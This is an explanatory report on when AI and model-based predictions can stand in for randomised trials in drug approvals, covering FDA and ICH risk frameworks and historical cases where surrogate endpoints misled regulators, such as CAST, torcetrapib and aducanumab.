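# When Model-Based Evidence Should Replace Experiments in High-Stakes Approvals

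## What a trial shows and what a model offers instead

Regulators rely mainly on tests to decide which medicines, medical devices and pesticides companies may sell, which parts an aircraft may carry and which reactors may run. Model-based evidence is a prediction or simulation that a company submits in place of a measured result, and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence to produce it. Whether a regulator should accept it depends on what information the missing test would have provided. Medicines show this best because they have the longest record of substitutes for direct evidence, some of which proved reliable and some of which failed.

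### What an approval decides

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must by law give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled investigations, that the drug has the effect its label promises. The company must also show that the drug is safe for its intended use. Since every drug has adverse effects, "safe" here means that the benefits outweigh the risks. In its draft guidance for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency adds that a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Reviewers therefore need to know roughly how much good a drug does and how often it hurts people, not just that it has some effect.

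Patients also get better or worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. Some recover on their own, and some feel better because they expect to. A doctor who knows which patients took the drug may see an improvement that is not there. For this reason, the FDA's rules require a valid comparison with a control group that did not get the drug.

### What random assignment adds

A randomised trial is an experiment that assigns treatment by chance. Some patients get the drug, others get a placebo (a dummy treatment) or the current standard of care, and investigators compare what happens to the groups.

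Random assignment matters because doctors ordinarily choose treatments according to how ill a patient is and whether the patient can afford the treatment and will take it, a distortion that *Advancing a Framework for Regulatory Use of Real-World Evidence* calls channeling bias. A comparison drawn from ordinary medical records therefore mixes the effect of the drug with the differences between the people who get it and the people who don't. Statisticians can adjust for the differences they have measured, but random assignment also deals with the unmeasured ones. Groups in a small trial can still differ by chance, as *A methodological framework for drug development in rare diseases* points out, but chance is then the only cause, and statisticians can calculate how large an error it is likely to produce. That calculation gives the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes compatible with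 the data.

A trial tests whether a treatment has an effect and estimates how large it is. The size matters because a very large trial can detect an effect too small for patients to care about, though the FDA treats even small effects on survival or irreversible illness as potentially meaningful.

A trial also turns up harms that nobody predicted, because investigators record whatever goes wrong in each group, whereas a model forecasts only the outcomes its builders put into it. But the FDA warns that a trial big enough to demonstrate effectiveness may enrol too few people, or treat them too briefly, to establish safety. Using a model to shrink or shorten a trial further reduces the chance of finding harms that are rare or slow to appear.

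The experiments that a model competes with are also imperfect. Trials often exclude people with other illnesses or poor physical function, and perhaps fewer than one in ten cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, according to *A Narrative Review of the Strengths and Limitations of Real-World Evidence*. Heavy dropout, or side effects that reveal who is taking the drug, can ruin even a well-designed trial.

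### Endpoints and effects

An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that a trial sets out to analyse. A clinical endpoint, such as whether someone has a stroke, directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, is an earlier or easier measurement that investigators use instead because they expect it to predict the clinical one. The patient-education body EUPATI notes in *Surrogate endpoint* that patients may not care about their blood pressure in itself, but it is a risk factor for heart attacks and strokes.

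The treatment effect is the difference in an outcome that the treatment causes. Suppose 70 of 100 people with a headache feel fine two hours after taking a tablet, and so do 40 of 100 who took a dummy pill. The effect of the tablet is 30 people in 100, not 70. For events that build up over time, such as deaths, researchers usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event under treatment divided by the rate without it. If untreated patients have strokes at a rate of 10 per 100 people a year and treated patients at a rate of 8, the hazard ratio is 0.8. A value below 1 favours the treatment. The ratio doesn't show how common the event is, so a fall from 10 strokes to 8 gives the same figure as a fall from 1 to 0.8, although the first prevents ten times as many strokes.

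Surrogates appeal to companies because another year of trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars in expenses and lost exclusive sales, as the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) estimates. Regulators grade surrogates by the evidence behind them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), the official US glossary, defines a surrogate as validated when clinical data strongly support the claim that an effect on it predicts a specific clinical benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but lacks those data. The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but doesn't state how strong the evidence is for each. The Federation of American Scientists criticises this omission in *Confirming Hope*.

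The US accelerated approval route lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit, or on an early clinical endpoint. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to check that the benefit is real. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports that more than one in ten new US drugs since 1992 have come through this route. Some of them have failed their confirmatory trials.

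### How much evidence approvals rest on now

New drugs are now approved on far fewer studies than in 2016. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, counted the studies supporting every novel drug that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The average fell from 3.41 to 1.39 over that period, and since 2017 the most common number has been one. The share of new drugs with three or more studies fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024, when 69.4% had only one. The count relies on entries in a public trial registry, and the newest drugs had had less time to accumulate them, so the latest figures may be somewhat low. Narayan and colleagues found no proof that patients are now at greater risk, since too little time has passed to tell.

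The FDA has since made the practice official. In February 2026 its then commissioner, Martin Makary, and its then head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, or results from related drugs. The FDA had generally expected two trials because a fluke is unlikely to happen twice. For a substance that does nothing, Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, put the chance of a falsely favourable result at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. They argue that modern drug developers rarely test inert substances, and that a second trial adds little if both have a poor control group or a dubious endpoint. Former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as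 Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. The June draft guidance takes the same approach, and the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), thinks the FDA may as a result have to justify any request for a second trial.

How safe this is depends on how likely the drug was to work in the first place, as the FDA acknowledges. Suppose 1,000 candidate drugs are tested in trials that detect a working drug nine times in ten. If half the candidates work, one trial each will produce about 450 true successes and 12 or 13 false ones. If only 50 work, it will produce 45 true successes and about 24 false ones, so about a third of the drugs that succeed will be useless. A second trial would remove nearly all of them. With only one trial, regulators have to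 use the other evidence to rule them out. And if a model supplied the endpoint in that trial, no other trial measures the real outcome.

### Four things a model can replace

The most limited substitution is to have a model take a measurement within a trial. Investigators still randomise, treat and follow patients, but software grades the biopsy or measures the tumour on the scan in place of a specialist. If the software makes the same mistakes in both groups, its errors mostly make the drug look less effective than it is. Errors that differ between the groups are more dangerous because they can create a false benefit. For example, a drug might change how tissue looks under a microscope without making anyone healthier, and the software could record that change as an improvement.

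A bolder approach uses a model to replace the long-term endpoint. For example, the trial might stop after six months, and the model would estimate from the measurements so far how many patients in each group will be alive in five years. Surrogate endpoints are a crude version of this. Accepting blood pressure as an endpoint in place of strokes means relying on a one-variable model in which lower pressure leads to fewer strokes. The history of surrogates is therefore evidence about AI predictions too, even those that draw on hundreds of variables. Because patients are still randomly assigned, researchers can attribute the early difference between the groups to the drug, but the trial no longer tests whether that difference leads to a difference in long-term outcomes.

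Replacing the control group goes further. Every patient in the trial takes the drug, and a model, or a set of past patients' records, supplies an estimate of how they would have fared without it. Nothing now guarantees that the patients resemble the people behind the estimate. The FDA accepts outside control groups in some circumstances, and its conditions are demanding:

- Doctors know well how the disease runs its course.
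- The outside group closely resembles the treated one, and its other treatments are very similar.
- The endpoint is objective and meaningful, and investigators define and measure it comparably in both groups.
- Observation starts from a comparable point.
- The effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it.

A hazard ratio of 0.8, which can be a worthwhile result in a randomised trial, would rarely meet the last of these.

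Finally, a model could replace the whole trial, with the company computing outcomes both with and without the drug. The closest case in the FDA draft is extending a drug's known effectiveness to a new group or a new form. Evidence that a disease and its response to treatment are similar in adults and children can sometimes support approval for children without a new effectiveness trial. A new dosage form can qualify if it produces similar drug levels in the body, though the agency may still want more safety data. Both cases rely on earlier trials in which the drug succeeded, and no such trials exist for a drug that nobody has taken.

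### Good forecasts and treatment effects

Losing random assignment is the largest jump in that sequence, because a model can be very good at predicting who will fall ill or die and still contain no information about what a treatment does. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from advanced lung cancer. A model accurately predicts survival from how fast a tumour was growing before treatment, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. A doctor might withhold radiotherapy from these patients, concluding that they will not live long enough to benefit, even though fast-growing tumours respond best to radiation.

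Some invented numbers show where the mistake lies. Suppose a hospital has always given radiotherapy to everyone.

| Alive after six months | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| With radiotherapy | 70% | 40% |
| Without radiotherapy | 68% | 20% |
| Effect of radiotherapy | 2 points | 20 points |

The hospital's records contain only the top row. A model trained on them can learn to predict 70% and 40% perfectly, but those figures don't show that radiotherapy helps the second group ten times as much as the first. If the hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, their survival falls to 20%. The gap between the groups widens from 30 points to 50, so the model separates likely survivors from the rest better than before. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025)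 that this can happen in a simple but general setting, and their simulations show that it doesn't require extreme treatment effects.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a more powerful algorithm would help, because all such data lack the same row. The US glossary has separate words for the two kinds of knowledge. A prognostic biomarker identifies who is likely to have an event, such as a recurrence of disease, while a predictive biomarker identifies who is more likely to respond, well or badly, to a particular product. Model builders who advertise "predictive accuracy" usually mean prognostic accuracy.

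A model's task depends on which part of the trial it replaces. A model that replaces the control group must estimate how the same patients would fare without the drug under current care. Researchers can sometimes estimate this from ordinary records, provided the records include every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, or they can find a method that corrects for the missing factors. A model that replaces the whole trial must also estimate how patients would fare with the drug, and hospitals have no records of patients taking a new drug. The model must therefore extrapolate from the effects of other drugs. The direct way to test whether it can do so is to compare the treatment effects it predicts with those measured in randomised trials.

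## Stating what the model will replace and what an error would cost

Before anyone tests a model, a reviewer needs to know which question it answers and who could be harmed if the answer is wrong. The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives companies seven steps for this. It applies to AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality in animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing or monitoring after approval. It doesn't apply to AI that companies use to discover drugs or for office work such as drafting a submission.

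The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and does not appear to have finalized it by early December 2026. In mid-2026 the agency still called it a draft on its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* web page. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left. Tala Fakhouri, a contact for the draft when the FDA issued it, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's work on AI. A final version may have a new title, because an executive order has led federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (FDA, 2026). Neither a draft nor a final guidance binds companies, which may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

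### A model that decides who goes home

The first step is to state the question of interest, which is the specific decision or concern that the model addresses. The FDA gives the example of a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing, but the results showed that some were at low risk. For its next trial, the company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants so they can go home. The question of interest is which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital.

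The second step is to define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and scope in answering the question, along with any other evidence the company will rely on. The model for Drug A uses each participant's baseline characteristics and laboratory results to sort people into high-risk and low-risk groups, and this alone determines who stays in hospital. If the company instead kept everyone in hospital and used the same model to decide whom nurses should check most often, that would be a different context of use, and evidence good enough for it might not be good enough for sending people home.

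The third step is to rate the model risk, which combines two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm would be if the decision were wrong, and the FDA recommends that companies also consider how likely the harm is. For Drug A, the model risk is high because both factors are high. The model's influence is high because its output is the only basis for the decision, and the consequence is high because a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction with nobody there to treat it.

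The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence of an error without regard to how they use the model, so a company can't call a decision low-stakes on the grounds that its model is accurate. Even an excellent model would get a high rating in this role, since the rating determines how much proof the company must supply, not whether the model is good enough.

### Adding a blood test

The FDA's other example gets a lower risk rating. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks the fill level of every vial from images. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

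Extra evidence could also lower the model risk for Drug A, although the FDA doesn't work through that case. Suppose a blood test a few hours after the dose detects early signs of the reaction, and a participant goes home only if both the model and the test indicate low risk. The consequence stays high, because a mistaken discharge is as dangerous as before. The model's influence falls, because the decision no longer depends on the model alone. If the test is informative enough to make that influence low, the model risk falls from high to medium, as it did for the vials.

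The new rating depends on how well the blood test works among the people whom the model calls low-risk, so the reviewer should ask about that group rather than about all participants. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 participants will have the reaction, and that the model alone would send 600 people home, including six of the 50. If the blood test catches 80% of reactions, and does so equally well among the people whom the model misses, only about one person will have the reaction at home. But if the test misses the same six people, perhaps because their reactions start late, it adds no protection. A test that the model already uses as an input would also add little, and the model for Drug A does use laboratory results.

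A company might also propose that a doctor confirm each discharge. If doctors nearly always accept the model's answer, its influence remains high. In such cases, the FDA asks companies to evaluate how well the person and the model perform together, not just the model by itself.

### Making the case for a model

In the fourth step, the company plans how to establish that the model is credible in its context of use. It describes the model's inputs, outputs and structure, the data used to build the model, and the training method. It also explains how it will evaluate the finished model on independent data, such as data from a different trial or health system. The FDA may ask for very little of this if the model risk is low, and for all of it and more if the risk is high. The agency strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it early.

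The company then carries out the plan (step five) and reports the results, with any departures from the plan (step six). In the seventh step, the company and the FDA judge whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the FDA lists several ways forward:

- The company adds other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence.
- It tests the model more rigorously or adds more development data.
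- It puts controls in place to limit the harm from errors.
- It changes the modelling approach.
- It revises the context of use or abandons it.

The blood test is an example of the first. It makes the decision safer without improving the model, which is a good outcome for a regulator.

Drug A is an unusually easy case for the fourth step because staff watched every participant for 24 hours in the earlier trials, so the company knows what happened to the participants the model would have classified as low-risk. Once low-risk participants go home, researchers will learn less about their reactions, so later data will be weakest on the people for whom the model's errors are most dangerous. The FDA warns that a model's performance can change over time and asks for continued monitoring where a model stays in use, but it discusses this mainly for manufacturing.

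The performance measures that the FDA lists also suit Drug A better than they suit some other substitutions. They include sensitivity, the share of people with the event whom the model correctly flags, and specificity, the share of people without the event whom it correctly clears. These measures show how well a model predicts who will have a reaction. A model that replaces a whole trial has to predict the drug's effect, and it could score well on all these measures without doing so. The lung cancer model, for example, predicted survival but not the benefit of radiotherapy. The FDA does ask companies to explain why their evaluation methods fit the context of use, which gives a reviewer grounds to reject a good score on the wrong measure.

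### How the other frameworks differ

The FDA credits the main ideas in its first three steps to V&V 40, a standard for judging computational models of medical devices that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. The society wrote it for physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stresses in an implant. Engineers build these models from known equations. They can check that the software solves the equations correctly (verification) and compare the results with physical measurements (validation). An AI model learns its relationships from data instead, which is why the FDA's fourth step covers in such detail where the data came from and whether the test data are separate from the data used to develop the model.

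The FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) covers a broader range of models, including AI and older techniques such as simulations of how the body absorbs and clears a drug. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common guidelines, adopted it in January 2026, and the FDA issued it as final guidance in June. M15 also draws on V&V 40. Companies fill in a table for each question, rate influence, consequence and risk as low, medium or high, and justify every rating.

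M15 differs from the AI draft in two ways that affect reviewers. When influence and consequence have different ratings, whichever matters more may determine the model risk. A company using M15 might therefore have to rate the blood-test version of Drug A as high-risk, whereas the draft's vial example points to medium. M15 also allows the question of interest to be broader than the model's own task, which affects how serious an error looks. For example, if software measures tumours in a cancer trial, a mistake seems minor when the question is whether it measures as well as a radiologist, but the same mistake could put a useless drug on the market when the question is whether the drug works. Reviewers should insist that the question of interest is the one they have to decide.

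Companies must also rate model impact, which the AI draft doesn't include. Model impact is how far the proposal departs from the evidence that regulators would normally expect. It is separate from risk, as a hypothetical case in ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026) shows. A company sells a drug given by infusion every four weeks, at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It wants to add a fixed dose to the label, because this would be more practical and might prevent errors in calculating doses. Regulators would typically expect a clinical study of the new regimen, but the company simulates the drug levels that patients would have.

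A fixed dose could give heavy patients too little of the drug and light patients too much. At 280 mg, someone weighing 70 kg would get the usual 4 mg/kg, someone weighing 50 kg would get 5.6 mg/kg, and someone weighing 112 kg would get 2.5 mg/kg. But in this example the company has already tested doses from 1 to 8 mg/kg in patients. At 2 mg/kg, 95% of them reached the range of drug levels associated with full benefit. At 8 mg/kg, 10% had mild reactions to the infusion, compared with 5% at the usual dose, and nobody had a serious adverse event.

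ICH rates the model's influence as medium because the trial results also carry substantial weight. It rates the consequence of an error as medium because rare serious harms at high drug levels remain possible. The model risk is therefore medium, but the model impact is high because there is no clinical study of the new regimen. A large departure from normal practice is reasonable in this case because the model only has to interpolate between doses that patients have taken.

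The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) released ten joint principles for AI in January 2026. The principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) include a clear context of use, validation in proportion to model risk, and assessment of the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. The document is a few pages long and describes no procedure. The law firm McGuireWoods notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that it is not formal industry guidance. The document mainly shows that European and American regulators agree on the vocabulary.

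### Naming the uncertainty

A risk rating shows how much an error would matter, but not what the missing test would have revealed. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, who develops biological drugs and advises regulators, address this problem in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026). They argue that every major evidence requirement should identify the uncertainty it is meant to resolve. They would have regulators accept a validated model, laboratory analysis or smaller study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and insist on a randomised trial if nothing else can.

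Epstein and Niazi compare biosimilars, which are near copies of existing biological medicines, with an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target that nobody has validated in humans. For biosimilars, laboratory comparisons can leave so little doubt that another efficacy trial adds almost nothing. For the Alzheimer's drug, the main uncertainty is whether acting on the target helps patients at all, and they argue that no model's confidence can settle that. They also want regulators to test models against real patient outcomes, not just other models, to see the training data and known failures, and to keep monitoring drugs after approval.

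The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review*, a preliminary set of recommendations from July 2026, suggests that the evidence required for a biomarker should depend on the uncertainty that its proposed use leaves.

The rule is useful because it makes both sides explain why a test exists. A company that wants to drop a trial has to show that its model answers the same question, and a regulator that wants to keep the trial can't rely on custom alone. The rule's weakness is that nobody can name in advance the unexpected harms a test might catch. The hospital stay for Drug A was meant to catch one known reaction, but staff would also have noticed others. A reviewer who lists only the known reaction may think the model replaces the whole stay. Reviewers should therefore count unexpected harm as a separate uncertainty.

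### No fixed pass mark

None of this specifies how accurate a model must be. The FDA writes that acceptance criteria should be stricter for high-risk models, but it gives no figures, and neither its Drug A example nor its Drug B example goes past the third step. A company can therefore learn from the draft that its model is high-risk, but not what would be enough to justify using it.

M15 comes somewhat closer, because the FDA and the other ICH regulators expect companies to set technical criteria in advance and explain how these reflect the model risk. In ICH's fixed-dose example, one criterion is that a low percentile of the simulated drug levels must fall no more than a certain percentage below the target range. But ICH uses letters instead of numbers, which it says is to avoid setting a precedent for other drugs. It also says that a model that misses some of its criteria may still be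 usable if the company can justify this scientifically.

Regulators have good reason not to set one threshold for every use. In the invented figures for Drug A, the model flags 44 of the 50 people who will have the reaction, a sensitivity of 88%. That might be acceptable for deciding whom nurses should check most often but not for deciding whom to send home. Regulators could still set a threshold for each context of use. Without one, the framework gives reviewers no way to judge whether six reactions at home are too many, so two reviewers could follow all seven steps and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

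Experts outside the agencies have asked for more guidance. Participants at a September 2025 meeting of about 40 specialists called for case studies on how to categorise risk and for clear expectations on validation, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Regulating AI and computational models in clinical trials*. The ICH example is a case study in categorising risk, but it does little to clarify expectations on validation.

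Until regulators publish numerical thresholds, the best time for a reviewer to settle one is during the early discussion of the plan. The company can then propose a threshold and justify it by the harm that errors would cause, before anyone has seen how the model performs on the test data. If they wait for the results, the company can argue for whatever threshold its model happens to meet.

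## Surrogate endpoints that misled regulators

An accuracy threshold protects patients only if the model predicts something that matters to them. In each of the five cases below, a drug improved its surrogate endpoint, and investigators measured the improvement correctly. The mistake was to infer from this improvement that patients would live longer or function better.

### Encainide and flecainide: calmer hearts, more deaths

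People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that patients with these arrhythmias have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications. Doctors therefore expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives.

Encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats very well. Bristol-Myers, which made encainide, ran a two-week trial that gave 125 patients one of three doses or a placebo. Extra beats fell by a median of 86% on the highest dose and rose by 11% on placebo, as the trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported in *B-M's Enkaid Should Be Approved for Symptomatic Ventricular Arrhythmias*. The FDA's advisers unanimously recommended approval based on four trials with about 450 patients in total. The FDA approved flecainide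 in 1985 and encainide in 1986, both for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that cause symptoms. Nobody had tested whether either drug helped people live longer. By April 1989, about 200,000 people were taking one of them.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had begun the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987 to find out. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack and whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs under observation. A drug suppressed the extra beats in about 75% of them, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), and only these patients were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. This design favoured the theory, because the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

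Investigators stopped encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs had increased the kind of death that doctors prescribed them to prevent. CAST continued with a third drug, moricizine, and later results showed that it also raised the risk of death.

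Within days, the FDA removed the milder arrhythmias from both labels but kept the life-threatening ones, for which it judged the benefit still worth the risk. Robert Temple, who ran the FDA office responsible, said that "only a small portion of the current use" fit the remaining indication, according to Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias*. Encainide stayed on the market until December 1991, when the company voluntarily withdrew it, as *Bristol-Myers Squibb Phasing Out Enkaid* reports.

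Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. The chairman of a congressional subcommittee cited an estimate of up to 3,000 deaths among patients with milder arrhythmias, but Pink Sheet reported that the figure came from an informal survey of cardiologists.

### Torcetrapib: better cholesterol, more deaths

People with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others. It also lowers LDL, the "bad" cholesterol.

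Pfizer tested torcetrapib in ILLUMINATE, a double-blind trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL had risen by 72.1% and LDL had fallen by 24.9% in the torcetrapib group, according to *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (2007). But that group also had a higher risk of major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.25) and of death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.58, confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19).

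Pfizer had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years. The trial ended after a median of 550 days because an independent board that reviewed safety data each month counted 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without it. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported that the board made this count on 1 December 2006 and that Pfizer ended the whole programme the next day. The FDA said it fully supported the decision. The surrogate had misled the company and many cardiologists, but the FDA had never approved torcetrapib, so the harm was limited to trial participants.

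The cause of torcetrapib's harm is still uncertain. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The rise in blood pressure does not clearly explain the harm, because patients with larger increases had lower mortality than those with smaller ones, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The investigators could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

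Evacetrapib, a later drug, also blocks CETP, lowers LDL and raises HDL cholesterol, but it doesn't raise aldosterone as torcetrapib does. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that 12.9% of patients on evacetrapib and 12.8% on placebo had a major cardiovascular event over a median follow-up of 26 months. Blocking CETP therefore doesn't seem dangerous in itself, so torcetrapib's other effects are the more likely cause of its harm. However, the large rise in HDL didn't reduce these events.

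### Bevacizumab: slower tumours, no longer life

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. Its surrogate endpoint in breast cancer was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer measurably grows or the patient dies. Spreading tumours kill patients with advanced cancer, so holding them back was expected to extend life. The drug had already lengthened survival in advanced colorectal cancer.

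The evidence for bevacizumab in breast cancer came from the E2100 trial, in which 722 patients with metastatic disease took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel, either alone or with bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 months to 11.8. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

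The FDA's advisers voted five to four against approving bevacizumab, but the agency granted its manufacturer, Genentech, accelerated approval in February 2008. Two confirmatory trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, combined bevacizumab with other chemotherapy drugs. The FDA estimated that the delay in tumour growth was shorter in these trials, at one to three months, and neither trial showed longer survival. When researchers pooled these trials with the earlier one, for a total of more than 2,400 patients, median survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 26.4 without it.

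Bevacizumab caused severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the bowel in some patients. The FDA proposed removing the breast cancer indication in December 2010. Genentech appealed, but the commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the indication in November 2011 after a public hearing. The drug remained on sale for other cancers, and European regulators continued to allow it for breast cancer with paclitaxel.

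The dispute was partly about whether delaying tumour growth is a benefit in itself. Genentech and many patients argued that it is, and that paclitaxel might be a better partner for the drug than the other chemotherapies. A small survival gain was also hard to detect, because patients in these trials lived for more than a year after their tumours grew and many took other treatments in that time. The FDA answered that nobody had shown that patients felt or functioned better during the extra months without tumour growth, while the side effects were certain. If patients don't feel better, the delay matters only if it predicts some other benefit, such as longer survival.

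### PI3K inhibitors: slower cancers and a survival warning

PI3K inhibitors block an enzyme that cancerous white blood cells need to grow. The FDA approved four of them for blood cancers between 2014 and 2021: idelalisib, copanlisib, duvelisib and umbralisib. Regulators again relied on progression-free survival or tumour shrinkage. Patients with chronic leukaemia or slow-growing lymphoma often live for many years, so trials that measure overall survival take a long time.

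The first results for idelalisib were excellent. In a trial of 220 patients with relapsed chronic lymphocytic leukaemia who were too frail for ordinary chemotherapy, adding idelalisib to the antibody rituximab gave a hazard ratio of 0.15 for progression or death. After a year, 92% of patients on idelalisib were alive, against 80% on placebo. For slow-growing lymphomas, the FDA relied on a study with no control group, in which tumours shrank substantially in 57% of 125 patients.

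Idelalisib's maker, Gilead, then tested it in combination with other drugs, including in healthier, previously untreated patients. In March 2016 the company stopped several of these trials. Across three of them, 7.4% of patients on idelalisib had died, compared with 3.5% of the other patients, and infections caused many of the deaths. In the trial of previously untreated leukaemia patients, the hazard ratio for death was 3.34. Few patients had died by then, so the confidence interval was wide (1.08 to 10.39), but all of it was above 1, indicating harm.

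Duvelisib showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In a trial of 319 patients with relapsed leukaemia, median progression-free survival was 13.3 months with duvelisib and 9.9 with ofatumumab, an antibody. After about five years of follow-up, however, median overall survival was 52.3 months with duvelisib and 63.3 with ofatumumab. The hazard ratio for death was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.51, compatible with a modest benefit, no difference or serious harm. Slowing a cancer is supposed to reduce deaths, but these results gave no sign that duvelisib did so.

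The FDA issued safety warnings about idelalisib in 2016 and duvelisib in 2022. Umbralisib's maker took it off the market in 2022 after survival data from a leukaemia trial raised the same concern, and the FDA withdrew its approval. The makers of idelalisib and duvelisib gave up their lymphoma indications, and copanlisib's maker later withdrew that drug. In April 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 16 to 0, with one abstention, that future approvals of PI3K inhibitors for blood cancers should rest on randomised trials. In August 2025 the agency asked companies, in draft guidance, to check survival data from cancer trials for signs of harm, even if survival is not the main endpoint.

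### Aducanumab: clearer brains, uncertain benefit

People with Alzheimer's disease have clumps of a protein called amyloid in their brains. Rare inherited mutations that increase production of harmful forms of amyloid cause the disease early in life, which is a strong reason to suspect that amyloid helps cause it in everyone. Aducanumab is an antibody that removes the clumps, and doctors can see this on brain scans.

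Biogen tested it in two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with more than 1,600 people in the early stages of the disease. The clinical endpoint was an 18-point scale of memory, judgement and everyday functioning. In March 2019 the company stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed. When it analysed the complete data, the trials disagreed:

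| After 18 months, high dose | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in amyloid | 71% | 59% |
| Clinical decline compared with placebo | 22% less | 2% more |

Biogen argued that too few ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough. In November 2020 none of the FDA's outside advisers agreed that EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. FDA officials told the advisers at that meeting that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate. In June 2021 the agency did use it as one, granting accelerated approval on the grounds that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's scientific staff had also opposed approval, and its statisticians had found no association between changes in amyloid and clinical outcomes in the two trials.

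Three advisers resigned in protest. At a list price of $56,000 a year, aducanumab could have cost Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the Institute for Progress. For drugs in this class that the FDA had approved on the basis of a surrogate, Medicare limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab.

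Defenders of the surrogate can reply that later antibodies that cleared amyloid did slow the disease. In an 18-month trial of 1,795 people, patients on lecanemab declined by 1.21 points, 27% less than the 1.66 points on placebo. In a trial of similar size, patients on donanemab declined by 0.7 points less than those on placebo. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024, both because of these clinical results.

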